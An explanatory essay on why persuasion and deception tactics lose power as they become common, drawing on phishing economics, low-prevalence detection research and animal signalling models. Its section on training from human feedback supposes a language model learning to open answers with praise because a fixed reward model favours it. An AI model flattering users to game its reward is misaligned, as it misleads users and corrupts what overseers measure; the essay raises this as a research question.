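# How persuasion and deception tactics lose power as they become common

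## Why a trick can stop working once it is common

In Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, a shepherd boy repeatedly fools the villagers into running to save a flock that is in no danger. When a wolf does come, they take his cry for another joke, and the wolf eats the sheep. Like the boy's false alarm, many tactics of persuasion and deception lose power with use. A *tactic* is a repeatable way of getting someone to believe, approve or do something, whether honest or deceptive. Some tactics are *exploits*, which win approval or compliance without the merit that the *evaluator* is looking for. The evaluator is whoever or whatever judges the message, such as a villager, a shopper, a paid rater or a piece of software.

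A tactic's *prevalence*, p, is the share of the messages people receive that use it, and s(p) is the chance that the tactic succeeds at that prevalence. If s falls as p rises, the tactic shows *negative frequency dependence*. The *prevalence loss* is the drop in a tactic's success caused by its own growing use. If a forged-invoice fraud starts to fail because firms bought better accounting software for unrelated reasons, that drop is not a prevalence loss.

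The fable also has only one liar. If there were ten shepherd boys and the villagers could not tell their voices apart, each boy's false alarm would make the villagers less likely to believe the other nine. A boy who held back would do very little to keep his own alarms believable. A tactic's success therefore depends partly on how many others use it, and each user has little reason to use it less.

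### Three meanings of frequency

"Common" can refer to a tactic's prevalence (the share of encounters that use it), to the number of times one person has met it, or to the share of encounters that are deceptive in any way. These can change independently. Suppose an office worker receives 1,000 emails a month, of which 20 are fraudulent requests, in the boss's name, to buy gift cards, and 80 are other frauds. The gift-card tactic has a prevalence of 2 percent, the deceptive share is 10 percent, and after six months the worker has met the tactic 120 times. A colleague who started this morning faces the same percentages but has not yet met the tactic. If the fraudsters replace half of the gift-card requests with fake parcel notices, the gift-card tactic's prevalence drops to 1 percent while the deceptive share stays at 10 percent. A sender with a large *repertoire*, the set of different tactics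 one sender can use, can therefore keep each tactic rare without deceiving less often.

The share of messages that are deceptive can be measured among all messages or only among those that look alike. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers respond to the second measure, the share of wolf cries that are false. If a wolf had come every time, they would have heard the cry just as often but would still come to help.

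Biologists have had to sort out the same confusion about which ratio matters. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) discusses damselflies. In many species, some females are coloured like males. Mating can take hours and exposes a female to predators, so she may gain by avoiding male attention. One explanation is that male-like females pass for males, which works only while they are few compared with real males. The other is that males learn to look for whichever female form is common, in which case only the proportions among the females matter. Both explanations involve negative frequency dependence, but a researcher who measured the wrong ratio could miss it. The same difficulty arises with forged invoices, whose success may depend on how common they are relative to genuine invoices or relative to other kinds of scam.

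### How prevalence lowers success

One reason a common trick can stop working is that people learn from their own encounters with it. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn what persuaders want and how they try to get it, and use that knowledge to cope with later attempts. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics, together with their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. This learning depends on how often each person meets the tactic, so it should be slow for one that most people meet once in a lifetime. It also needs feedback, because someone who never finds out that a review was fake learns nothing from having believed it.

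Warnings get around both limits because many people can learn from one person's loss. For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Nine percent of those who had already heard of the scam lost money, compared with 34 percent of those who had not. News stories were the most common source of such knowledge, and more than 40 percent of respondents had learned about frauds by word of mouth. The survey cannot show that prior knowledge produced the whole gap, because the type of scam also mattered. Only 3 percent of those who reported a tax-collection scam lost money, compared with 47 percent of those who reported an online purchase scam. If the scams people had heard of were also less convincing, that would explain some of the difference.

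General suspicion rises and falls with the share of messages that are deceptive. A person who expects more lies will believe less of everything, including honest messages and new tricks. How much suspicion is worthwhile depends on that share and on how much harm comes from believing a lie or doubting the truth. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers had good reason to doubt the boy, but they lost their sheep because they ignored a true warning.

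The remaining route needs no change of mind in anyone. Deceivers can crowd each other out. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, applied the economics of overfishing to phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords and money. Let X be the pool of dollars that phishers could steal and E the total hours they put in. The pool regrows at a rate f(X), as people open accounts and pay in wages, and phishers harvest H dollars per unit of time:

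dX/dt = f(X) − m·H

The factor m is at least 1, because a victim who loses one dollar tends to guard the rest better. In a steady state the pool stays the same size, so H = f(X)/m. More effort keeps the pool smaller, so as effort increases, the sustainable harvest rises from zero to a peak and then falls. No phisher can keep others out of the pool, so newcomers keep arriving until the average take per hour, H/E, falls to a, roughly what a phisher could earn per hour doing something else.

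Suppose, for illustration, that phishers who work a total of E hours a day take in E(100 − E) dollars, an average of 100 − E dollars per hour. If the cost of an hour's phishing, a, is 20 dollars, phishers keep joining until they work 80 hours a day in total and take in 1,600 dollars, which only just covers their costs. A single gang in control of the whole pool would stop at 40 hours, take in 2,400 dollars and keep 1,600 of it as profit. If better software then cuts a to 10 dollars, the competing phishers increase their work to 90 hours and their total take falls to 900 dollars.

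Herley and Florêncio therefore concluded that a rising volume of phishing is a sign of failure, and that the easier phishing gets, the less it earns in total. This holds only where effort has already passed the peak. On the same invented curve, lowering a from 60 dollars to 50 would raise the total haul from 2,400 to 2,500. They drew their curve with the equilibrium beyond the peak and gave no figure for the pool, so the paper is better evidence that crowding can happen than that it had happened by 2008. Crowding also differs from the other routes because, with m equal to 1, a fresh target is exactly as gullible as before. The phisher earns less only because others have already reached so many of the targets.

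### Recognition, resistance and tactics that gain from being common

Learning and warnings both produce *recognition*, which is noticing that a tactic is in use. But a tactic loses power only when people develop *resistance*, meaning that it no longer moves them, and recognition does not guarantee resistance. One respondent told DeLiema and colleagues, "I suspected it was a scam very early on", and then described ignoring the suspicion. Most people can recognise a flatterer and enjoy the flattery anyway. People can also develop resistance without recognition, as when readers stop looking at the corner of a page where advertisements usually appear and could not say when they stopped. A survey that asks people whether they can spot a tactic measures only recognition, so its results may be a poor guide to how well the tactic still works.

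Some tactics succeed more often as they become more common, which is called *positive frequency dependence*. Poisonous frogs, for example, have bright colours that predators must learn to associate with poison. *Unexpected colour pattern variation in mimetic frogs* sets out the usual expectation: because predators learn to avoid the patterns they meet, selection favours the most common one, and a frog with a novel pattern is at a disadvantage. Stop signs work in a similar way, since a driver who has seen thousands of them obeys a red octagon at once. Much depends on what the evaluator finds out after each encounter, because familiarity strengthens a signal that usually turns out to be true and weakens one that usually turns out to be a trick. Harmless animals that copy a poisonous neighbour are subject to both effects. They need predators that have learned to avoid the pattern, but if the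 mimics become too common, predators learn that the pattern is often harmless.

### From mimicry to the arms race for attention

Edward Bagnall Poulton stated this idea in 1884 for predators and the colours of their prey. Falk and colleagues sort negative frequency dependence, in which a trait works less well as it becomes more common, into three main forms, and each has a fair counterpart among human tricksters. In the first, predators form a search image for common prey, much as people learn to recognise a familiar sales pitch. In the second, mimics fool predators only while they are few compared with the animals they copy, and experiments with captive starlings support this. Such mimics resemble false alarms among true ones. In the third, animals get at a guarded resource indirectly, as when small males slip past a larger rival to reach the females. These animals do well while they are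 few and worse as they multiply, which closely resembles crowding among human tricksters.

Deceivers can also improve. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which produces a counter-adaptation and may lead to runaway escalation. Its "life-dinner principle" holds that the side with more at stake may out-evolve the other, as when a rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner. The paper also uses the idea of an arms race to explain why birds that cuckoos exploit are so good at detecting cuckoo eggs but so bad at detecting cuckoo nestlings, an example of a defence that works against one trick but not another. The defenders don't necessarily win. One side may drive the other extinct, one or both may settle at an optimum, or the race may go on in cycles.

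Forty-five years later McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the life-dinner principle into equations and found that other conditions easily override it. The most important is the rare-enemy principle, that prey evolve little defence against a predator they seldom meet. In their first model the strength of selection on prey to escape attack is

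S = aN_y / (μN_x + apN_y)

where N_y and N_x are the numbers of predators and prey, a is the rate at which each predator attacks (a different a from the phisher's wage), p is the share of attacks that succeed and μ is the prey's death rate from everything else. Take a and μ as 1 and p as one half, purely for illustration. With one predator for each prey animal, S is about 0.67, and with one for every hundred it is about 0.01. Being eaten is just as bad in both cases. What has changed is how often an individual faces the danger, and a rare attacker gets the benefit. The model is about inherited traits, but people too have limited attention to spend on defences, and it would be odd if they spent much of it on tricks they hardly ever meet.

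Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) gave a reason to doubt that defenders ever catch up permanently. Game theory predicts stable end-points partly because its models allow only a few strategies. Enquist and colleagues argued that under more realistic assumptions the equilibrium disappears and exploitative strategies dominate, and that this matters equally for human interactions.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2018) applied the same idea to advertising and social media in *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention*, a column for the magazine *Locus*, and drew a more hopeful conclusion. Doctorow recalled that the slogan "Use Pear's Soap" once sold soap but now looks quaint. The online game Farmville, which took up millions of evenings, and the breathless headlines of the website Upworthy also lost their appeal. Doctorow argued from these examples that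 the political targeting sold by the firm Cambridge Analytica, even if it worked as advertised, would probably not work for long: "today's devastating superweapon will be tomorrow's stone axe." Doctorow acknowledged that a minority of people never adapt. Slot machines can profit from this minority because each of them loses enough money to make up for everyone who got bored, but an election campaign can't rely on so few people because it needs a great many voters.

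The essay is weak evidence because it offers well-chosen anecdotes but no measurements, and players can leave a game for a newer one without having become resistant to the first. Its examples also don't separate how often one person has met a trick from how common the trick is. Doctorow played the browser game *Universal Paperclips* for half a day and then abruptly lost interest, which came from his own exposure and would have happened even if nobody else had ever played. Upworthy's headlines are a closer example of a trick losing power because it is common, since the style lost its appeal while everyone was posting it.

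### Training on human feedback

The birds, shoppers and villagers in these cases are all evaluators who can change. The training of AI language models, programs that write text, often relies on a different sort of evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing raters two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They use those choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers as the raters would probably judge them. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and if A scores one point higher, raters should prefer it about 73 percent of the time.

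In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. Developers usually penalize the policy for drifting too far from the model they started with. Human feedback is now one part of a longer process in which models also imitate good examples and practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is still the main way to fit a model to preferences that nobody can write down as a rule. Until developers change the reward model, it is a *fixed evaluator*, which means its scoring does not change however often the same tactic appears.

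Suppose that raters slightly favour answers that open by praising the question, and that the reward model has learned this preference. The policy then learns to open ten thousand answers with praise. A person who read them all would have lost patience early on. Does anything in training respond to the repetition as that reader would, so that praise earns less reward as it becomes common, or does praise lose its effect only after release, when the public sees the same compliment in every conversation?

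## How much suspicion pays when deception is rare or frequent

A reader who has met the same compliment a hundred times can learn to discount it, but suspicion has a price, because a suspicious reader also turns away honest messages. Let p now be the share of messages that are deceptive in any way, B what a receiver gains by trusting an honest message, and C what the receiver loses by trusting a deceptive one. Rejecting a message brings neither gain nor loss. Someone who trusts everything gets, on average,

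(1 − p)B − pC

per message, which is more than zero as long as p is below B/(B + C). Suppose, for illustration, that a fraud costs nine times what an honest email is worth, so that B = 1 and C = 9. The limit is then 10 percent. With nothing else to go on, the receiver should believe every message while fewer than one in ten is deceptive, and none once the share is higher. The office worker with 100 frauds among 1,000 emails sits exactly on the line.

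The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If saving the flock matters fifty times as much as avoiding a wasted run, the villagers in the fable should keep coming until more than 98 percent of the boy's cries are false. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) describes the same trade-off in animal signals. Alarm calls are easy to exploit because ignoring a real predator can be fatal. The capuchin monkeys in the study can also look around, which takes less effort than fleeing and is safer than ignoring the call. When monkeys are competing for food, a setting in which some give false alarms, listeners run away less often but look around about as often as usual. Similarly, an office worker asked to buy gift cards can phone the boss first.

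### Weighing the evidence

Most messages come with clues. A clue's *likelihood ratio* is how often it appears in deceptive messages divided by how often it appears in honest ones. If 20 percent of fraudulent emails and 2 percent of honest ones demand a reply within the hour, the demand has a likelihood ratio of 10. The receiver should reject a message when the expected loss from trusting it exceeds the expected gain, which happens when

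likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (B/C)

With B = 1 and C = 9, the right-hand side is 11 when 1 percent of messages are deceptive, about 2.1 at 5 percent and 0.44 at 20 percent. At 1 percent, a demand for a quick reply is not quite enough to justify rejecting an email. Among 10,000 emails, 20 of the 100 frauds demand a quick reply, but so do 198 of the 9,900 honest emails. Only about 9 percent of the urgent emails are therefore fraudulent, which is under the 10 percent limit. At 5 percent, the same demand is far more than enough to justify rejection. At 20 percent, the receiver rejects by default and accepts a message only if its features are at least 2.25 times as common in honest mail as in frauds.

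An invented example shows how often deception succeeds against a receiver who follows this rule. Suppose the receiver gives each message a score, x, for how suspicious it looks. Honest messages score 0 on average and deceptive ones 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of a score is then e^(2x − 2). If the rule requires a ratio of k, the receiver should reject every message that scores above 1 + ½ ln k. This gives the following results.

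| Deceptive share | Ratio needed to reject | Deceptive messages that succeed | Honest messages rejected | Successful deceptions per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 58% | 1% | 6 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 27% | 8% | 13 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 8% | 28% | 16 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 2% | 54% | 9 |

In every row, the receiver reasons correctly and is equally good at telling honest from deceptive messages. But a deceptive message is about seven times as likely to succeed at 1 percent as at 20 percent, because catching more of the rare ones would mean rejecting too much honest mail. Rare predators have a similar advantage under the rare-enemy principle. Deceivers as a group gain little by multiplying, since twenty times as many attacks produce fewer than three times as many victims. Beyond a certain point the total number of victims falls, as it does on the phishing curve that Herley and Florêncio drew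 for a different reason.

Rarity protects a deception less when the stakes are higher. If C were 99 instead of 9, the ratio needed to justify rejecting a message when 1 percent are fraudulent would be 1, so the receiver should reject any message that looks slightly more like fraud than honest mail. Someone who can authorise large payments has reason to be that wary.

### Why people miss what is rare

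People don't read every message with the same care, although the rule assumes they do. They miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. The effect was found in visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and misses rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn.

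More misses do not by themselves show that people are making a mistake, because the rule recommends some misses. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such tasks, separates two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, which in the invented example is the gap of 2 between the average scores. The *criterion* is how much evidence a person wants before calling something a target. A rational receiver who faces rarer targets changes only the criterion. Wolfe's team had people search simulated X-ray images of baggage for guns and knives. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) report in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that misses in that task rose considerably as prevalence fell from 50 to 2 percent, mainly because people shifted their criterion and became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

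When targets were rare, some of the people Lyu and colleagues tested failed to report even unmistakable ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers also look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10 and 50 percent prevalence in 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

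The clearest evidence that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare comes from a simulated security job in which anyone who looked could see the answer. For *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues had 24 volunteers watch lists of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes and press a key whenever the newest entry exactly matched an earlier one in its column. They detected 83 percent of the matches when 20 percent of updates contained one, but 72 percent when only 5 percent did. Almost all of the difference arose at the faster pace. At sixteen updates a minute, detection fell from 77 to 56 percent when matches were rarer, while at eight it stayed at about 89 percent. Each combination of pace and prevalence had only six volunteers, and the test of whether the effect of rarity depended on pace fell just short of statistical significance. If the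 pattern is real, rarity does most harm to people in a hurry, including many people reading email.

### Rare attacks in the inbox

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested for the effect in email, using a simulation of clerical work in which participants handled 300 email interactions involving sensitive personal information. Cyberattacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate, and accuracy declined along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. On such a curve, accuracy drops by the same amount each time the attack rate halves, whether from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1.

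The experiment supports the direction of the effect better than the exact curve. It tested only three attack rates, which makes it hard to tell one curve shape from another. At 1 percent, 300 emails contain only three attacks, so a participant can only miss none, a third, two thirds or all of them. Any experiment at realistic rates has this problem, and real rates may be lower still. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, say that targets appear in well below 1 percent of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

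In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) ran three later experiments in which people sorted emails into legitimate and not legitimate. They found in the second that low phishing prevalence can reduce sensitivity. This is worse than a change of criterion, because people who have lost sensitivity reject more honest mail for each extra attack they catch by becoming more suspicious. In the third experiment, heavy email loads could also lower accuracy when half the emails were phishing.

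Detection was close to chance in all three experiments, and participants were overconfident. Poor detection makes prevalence matter more. If the gap between the average scores in the invented example shrinks from 2 to 0.5, individual clues hardly affect a rational receiver's decision. The receiver lets practically every attack through when 1 percent of messages are attacks, and rejects more than nine in ten honest messages when 20 percent are.

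Some experiments find no loss of sensitivity, or no significant effect at all. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, studied fake identity documents and found that people were more willing to accept mismatches when they were rare, but their sensitivity did not change. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the email findings with real emails and phishing rates of 1, 3, 5 and 20 percent. Sensitivity, criterion and miss rates did not differ significantly between the groups. With so few attacks per person, the study could have missed a real effect, but its result is a reason to be less confident in the claim about email than in the claim about visual search, which rests on far more experiments.

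If the effect does hold for email, people become more likely to fall for each remaining attack as filters remove more of them, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox." The total number of victims can still fall. In the invented example, 1,000 emails include 200 attacks, of which 16 succeed. A filter that removes 192 of the attacks leaves 8 among 808 emails, or about 1 percent. Each remaining attack's chance of success rises from 8 to 58 percent, but only about 5 succeed. The filter has stopped 96 percent of the attacks and prevented about 70 percent of the losses. By Wolfe's figures, a thousand searches would likewise produce about 35 misses at 50 percent prevalence but only 3 at 1 percent.

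A filter could do net harm if it caught only crude frauds that nobody would have believed. Suppose that the 8 good forgeries were the only real danger, and that the 192 crude ones kept the reader on guard. For a reader with one general level of alertness, removing the crude ones would raise the expected number of successful forgeries from less than 1 to nearly 5. But that reader would also stop rejecting about two hundred honest emails, which on these invented stakes is worth more than the extra losses. A perfectly rational reader would avoid the extra losses by judging each forgery against the honest emails it resembles, whatever else was in the inbox.

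Sawyer and Hancock also considered using the effect as a weapon, by creating conditions in which an adversary's staff would miss attacks. A lone fraudster would struggle to do this to an ordinary inbox, because everyone else who writes to it also affects the attack rate. Defenders can try the reverse and make targets common again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms, as expected from the rule. Companies try something similar when they send their staff mock phishing emails.

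### When rarity makes people more suspicious

One set of experiments seems to contradict all this. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who saw a steady share of blue dots did not change. Neither warning people that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to stay consistent prevented the effect. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants counted fewer shades as blue.

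Levari and colleagues then replaced the dots with tasks closer to social judgment. When threatening faces became rare, people saw threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. People also rejected ambiguous research proposals they had earlier approved when unethical ones became rare. A receiver who behaved this way with deception would respond to a drop in fraud by mistaking more innocent messages for fraud, whereas under the rule, the receiver should become less suspicious as fraud becomes rarer.

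Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, worked out much of the reason. They reran the dot task with 51 people, once with feedback after every answer and once without. The share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50 to 10 percent without warning. With feedback, people became less willing to call a dot blue, as in the low-prevalence effect, but without it they became more willing. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both versions, so the criterion had shifted. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave much the same result, except that people who did the version with feedback first did not widen the category in the version without it. They seemed to carry over what they had learned about how rare the targets were.

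Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people keep track of. Without it, people notice only that they are saying "no" more often, suspect that they have become too strict, and start saying "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, they see their mistakes. When nearly everything is a non-target, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so people say "yes" less often.

Expertise may work in a similar way to feedback. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were readier to diagnose a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were readier when they were rare, though the difference between the groups was only modestly significant. But feedback doesn't explain everything, because the volunteers in *Cyber Vigilance* received none during the 40-minute watch and still missed more matches when matches were rare. An exact match leaves no doubtful cases to reclassify, so inattention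 could have increased misses with nothing to offset it. In another experiment that Lyu and colleagues cite, fingerprint examiners showed the low-prevalence effect with feedback and no shift in either direction without it.

For deception, the low-prevalence effect therefore seems more likely among people who read messages in the course of other work and find out when they have been too suspicious. Email tends to provide that feedback, since a clerk who deletes a genuine invoice hears from the supplier but may hear nothing for months after giving away a password. Widening seems more likely among people who judge one item after another and rarely learn whether they were right, such as moderators who review posts for scams. This is an inference from experiments with dots, shapes, faces and simulated inboxes, as no experiment described here tested either group on deceptive messages at work.

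Widening would also affect borderline tactics most. A reviewer who sees scams all day might find a mildly misleading advertisement respectable, even though it would look dishonest to a reviewer who rarely sees an outright scam. A tactic can then lose power because cruder tactics have become rare, even if it is as common as before.

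## Models and animal evidence that deceivers do worse as they multiply

How suspicious a receiver should be depends on how common deception is, and how common deception becomes depends on how well it works. When many independent senders each use whatever works best, the two can come into balance. Take an invented tactic, and let x be the share of messages that use it. The tactic succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − x), while an honest message succeeds with probability 0.15 whatever x is. The first sender to try the tactic succeeds 60 percent of the time, four times as often as an honest sender, so others copy it. Once half of all messages use it, it succeeds 30 percent of the time, which is still worth copying. Senders stop switching when

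0.6(1 − x) = 0.15

which happens at x = 0.75. The balance is stable. If x rises to 0.9, the tactic succeeds only 6 percent of the time, and some senders go back to honesty.

At x = 0.75 the tactic has lost its whole advantage. Three-quarters of messages are deceptive, and every sender succeeds 15 percent of the time, just as they all did before anyone used the tactic. A single sender who controlled every message would have stopped at a much lower x. A stronger tactic would not help senders for long. If the tactic succeeded 90 percent of the time when rare, x would settle at about 0.83, and the tactic would again succeed 15 percent of the time. Its initial strength determines how common it becomes, but its final success rate depends on how often honest messages succeed.

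This result depends on the assumption that honest messages keep succeeding at the same rate. Suppose instead that receivers who have met the trick too often start to distrust everything, so that an honest message succeeds with probability 0.15(1 − x). The tactic then works four times as well as honesty at every x below 1, and senders keep switching to it until none are honest and receivers believe nothing. Negative frequency dependence therefore stops a deception from taking over only if the deception's success rate falls proportionally faster than that of honest messages.

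### When deceivers and cooperators can coexist

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, found a similar divide between balance and collapse. In their model, pairs of animals meet repeatedly and can help each other. When one helps, it loses c and its partner gains b. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they conceal this, for example by waiting until nobody is watching, and each loses d by doing so. Cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors in a share s of encounters. They also fail to see through a deceiver with probability q, so they help deceivers in a share q + s − qs.

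If q is constant, deceivers and cooperators cannot coexist for long. Either deception is too weak to spread, or deceivers replace the cooperators entirely. In the second case, the deceivers have nobody left to fool but still use resources on concealment. Honest defectors, who save those resources, then replace them.

McNally and Jackson then set q equal to one minus the deceivers' share of the population, so that deception nearly always works when it is rare and hardly ever when it is the norm. A lone deceiver among cooperators earns b − d, while the cooperators earn b − c, so deception spreads if d is less than c. A lone cooperator among deceivers loses cs by helping them occasionally, while each deceiver loses d. The cooperator does better if cs is less than d. Each type can therefore invade a population of the other when

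cs < d < c

The paper prints the condition for the cooperator's invasion the other way round, but its own payoffs give this one. For the mixture to last, it must also keep out honest defectors. If x is the deceivers' share at the balance, this requires

b(1 − s)(1 − x)² > d

The left-hand side is the value of the extra help that a deceiver gets and an open defector doesn't. If helping takes a lot from the helper relative to the benefit it provides, deceivers can become so common that concealment is no longer worthwhile. Open defectors then take over after all.

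McNally and Jackson used b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2 in one of their graphs. With those values and, for illustration, d = 0.2, deceivers settle at about 32 percent of the population. The first deceiver earns 1.3 per round while everyone else earns 1. Once the deceivers' share settles, deceivers and cooperators both earn about 0.56, so both are worse off than if deception had never appeared.

The formula for q is an assumption that McNally and Jackson chose for simplicity, suggesting that cooperators might learn to spot deceivers they meet often. The model therefore shows what follows if deception fails more as it spreads, but it isn't evidence that this happens. Their data on 24 primate species concern a different idea, that cooperation creates openings for deceivers. Observers had reported more deception in species that engaged in more of three kinds of cooperation: forming coalitions,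 sharing food and caring for others' young. The relationship held after McNally and Jackson allowed for brain size and for how much research each species had received. This supports the idea, though they cautioned that most of the reports were anecdotes.

A balance can also arise when skill at deception has a drawback. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, modelled players who could deceive anyone less sophisticated than themselves, but whose extra sophistication reduced their payoff. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, players of different levels could coexist because this reduction cancelled the more sophisticated players' extra winnings.

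### Why bluffing persists

Threats are a hard case for honest communication, because the two sides want opposite things. In a game that the biologist Magnus Enquist devised in 1985, two animals compete for something they can't share. Each knows whether it is weak or strong but can't see which the other is. Each gives one of two signals, neither of which takes any effort, and then flees, attacks, or attacks only if the other stays. In an honest population, strong animals give one signal, and weak animals give the other and yield to the strong. A weak animal that gives the strong signal is bluffing.

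Biologists have disagreed about whether bluffing can last in this game. In 2009, Szalai and Számadó reported that simulated populations often settled into mixtures of honest animals and bluffers. They allowed only eight strategies but tried about 10,000 combinations of costs and benefits. Helgesen and colleagues later allowed all 324 strategies, tried 12 combinations and found no lasting mixture.

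In *When honesty and cheating pay off*, Számadó (2017) reran the simulations to find out which differences mattered. Allowing the full set of strategies made the least difference. Bluffing became less common with the critics' payoffs but didn't disappear. The starting population and the range of costs and benefits mattered most. Populations that began with the eight strategies often reached honest signalling or a mixture of honesty and bluffing, while those that began with a random assortment mostly ended with no meaningful signals. In the range of costs and benefits that Helgesen and colleagues had used, signalling hardly ever lasted, whatever the other settings.

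The settings that removed bluffing generally removed honest signals too. Számadó argued that a small starting set is more realistic because threat displays probably grow out of cues that are already informative, such as the opening movement of an attack. This assumption is plausible, but it also favours Számadó's earlier result, and a simulation can't measure how much real animals lose by fighting. The safest conclusion is that bluffers and honest signallers can coexist under some conditions, but not necessarily all.

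Some real animals bluff. Male green frogs with larger bodies have deeper croaks, which scare off rivals, and The New York Times (2006) reported that some small males lower their voices to sound bigger. Stomatopods, burrowing crustaceans that can deliver crushing blows, raise their claws at intruders even just after moulting, when their new shells are soft. Rivals back down because the threat may be real. The rule for the boy's wolf cries applies here too. If a beating would harm a rival nine times as much as gaining the territory would benefit it, the rival should heed a deep croak as long as fewer than 90 percent of deep croaks are bluffs.

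Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006), in *Why Animals Lie*, added another reason why listeners keep believing signals that are sometimes deceptive. A signal often reaches several listeners, who have different things to gain or lose. A male frog's mating call, for example, attracts females but also rival males who try to intercept them. Sometimes the caller attacks whoever approaches, which drives off the rivals. Females are occasionally attacked too, but they still do better by trusting the call than by ignoring it. In the model, substantial deception can therefore persist while listeners keep believing the signal. The model's equations can describe either individuals who learn or populations that evolve, so the mechanism could in principle apply to people. Reeve told The New York Times that the model still needed detailed experimental tests.

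### Waves of honesty and deception

In other models, the mix of honest and dishonest signals never settles. van Baalen (2003) studied alarm calls between animals whose interests partly conflict and found that they use a single signal when the temptation to cheat is low. When the temptation is higher, honest senders may need a new signal once cheats have made the old one unreliable. Shiojiri, Ozawa and colleagues (2010), in *Herbivore-Specific, Density-Dependent Induction of Plant Volatiles*, describe how this might work in plants. When caterpillars attack a cabbage, the plant gives off a scent that attracts the caterpillars' enemies. Many plants give off more scent when they have more caterpillars, so a hunting wasp can use the scent to find the most prey. A plant that gives off a strong scent with few caterpillars on it gets protection, but the wasp finds little prey. Such cheats do well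 while honest plants are common. Once there are too many cheats, a plant with a new, honest signal does better, until cheats copy that signal too. According to Shiojiri and colleagues, models of this "cry wolf" game predict lasting waves of honest and dishonest signals under a broad range of conditions.

The invented tactic that settled at x = 0.75 had no such waves because honest senders had no other signal to switch to. When they do have one, a single measurement of a tactic's success may be misleading, because it could be taken while the tactic is new and effective or after it has spread too far, and neither result would be a stable value.

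Shiojiri and colleagues also looked for a plant that cries wolf. They let 3, 15 or 30 diamondback moth caterpillars feed on cabbage seedlings for a day, removed them and gave parasitic wasps a choice between two plants. The wasps preferred damaged plants to undamaged ones but didn't distinguish between light and heavy damage. With kale, the same species of wasp preferred the more heavily damaged plants. The cabbages gave off about the same total amount of scent however many caterpillars had fed on them, which fits the cry-wolf strategy. But none of the wasps had hunted before, and the researchers expected inexperienced wasps to be the easiest to fool. They didn't test whether experienced wasps learn to ignore the scent, or whether dishonest plants do worse as they multiply. Both plants are also crops, and farmers' choices rather than wasps may have shaped their scents.

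### Rare enemies

Over many generations, a deceiver's success also depends on how strongly natural selection favours defences against it. To weigh the life-dinner principle against the rare-enemy principle, McLean and colleagues compared selection on prey with selection on predators. Let a be the rate at which each predator attacks, p the share of attacks that succeed, N_y and N_x the numbers of predators and prey, and μ_y and μ_x their death rates from causes unrelated to the hunt. Let k measure how easily failed hunts starve a predator. Selection is stronger on prey than on predators only when

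k < (ap)² × (N_y/N_x) × (μ_y/μ_x)

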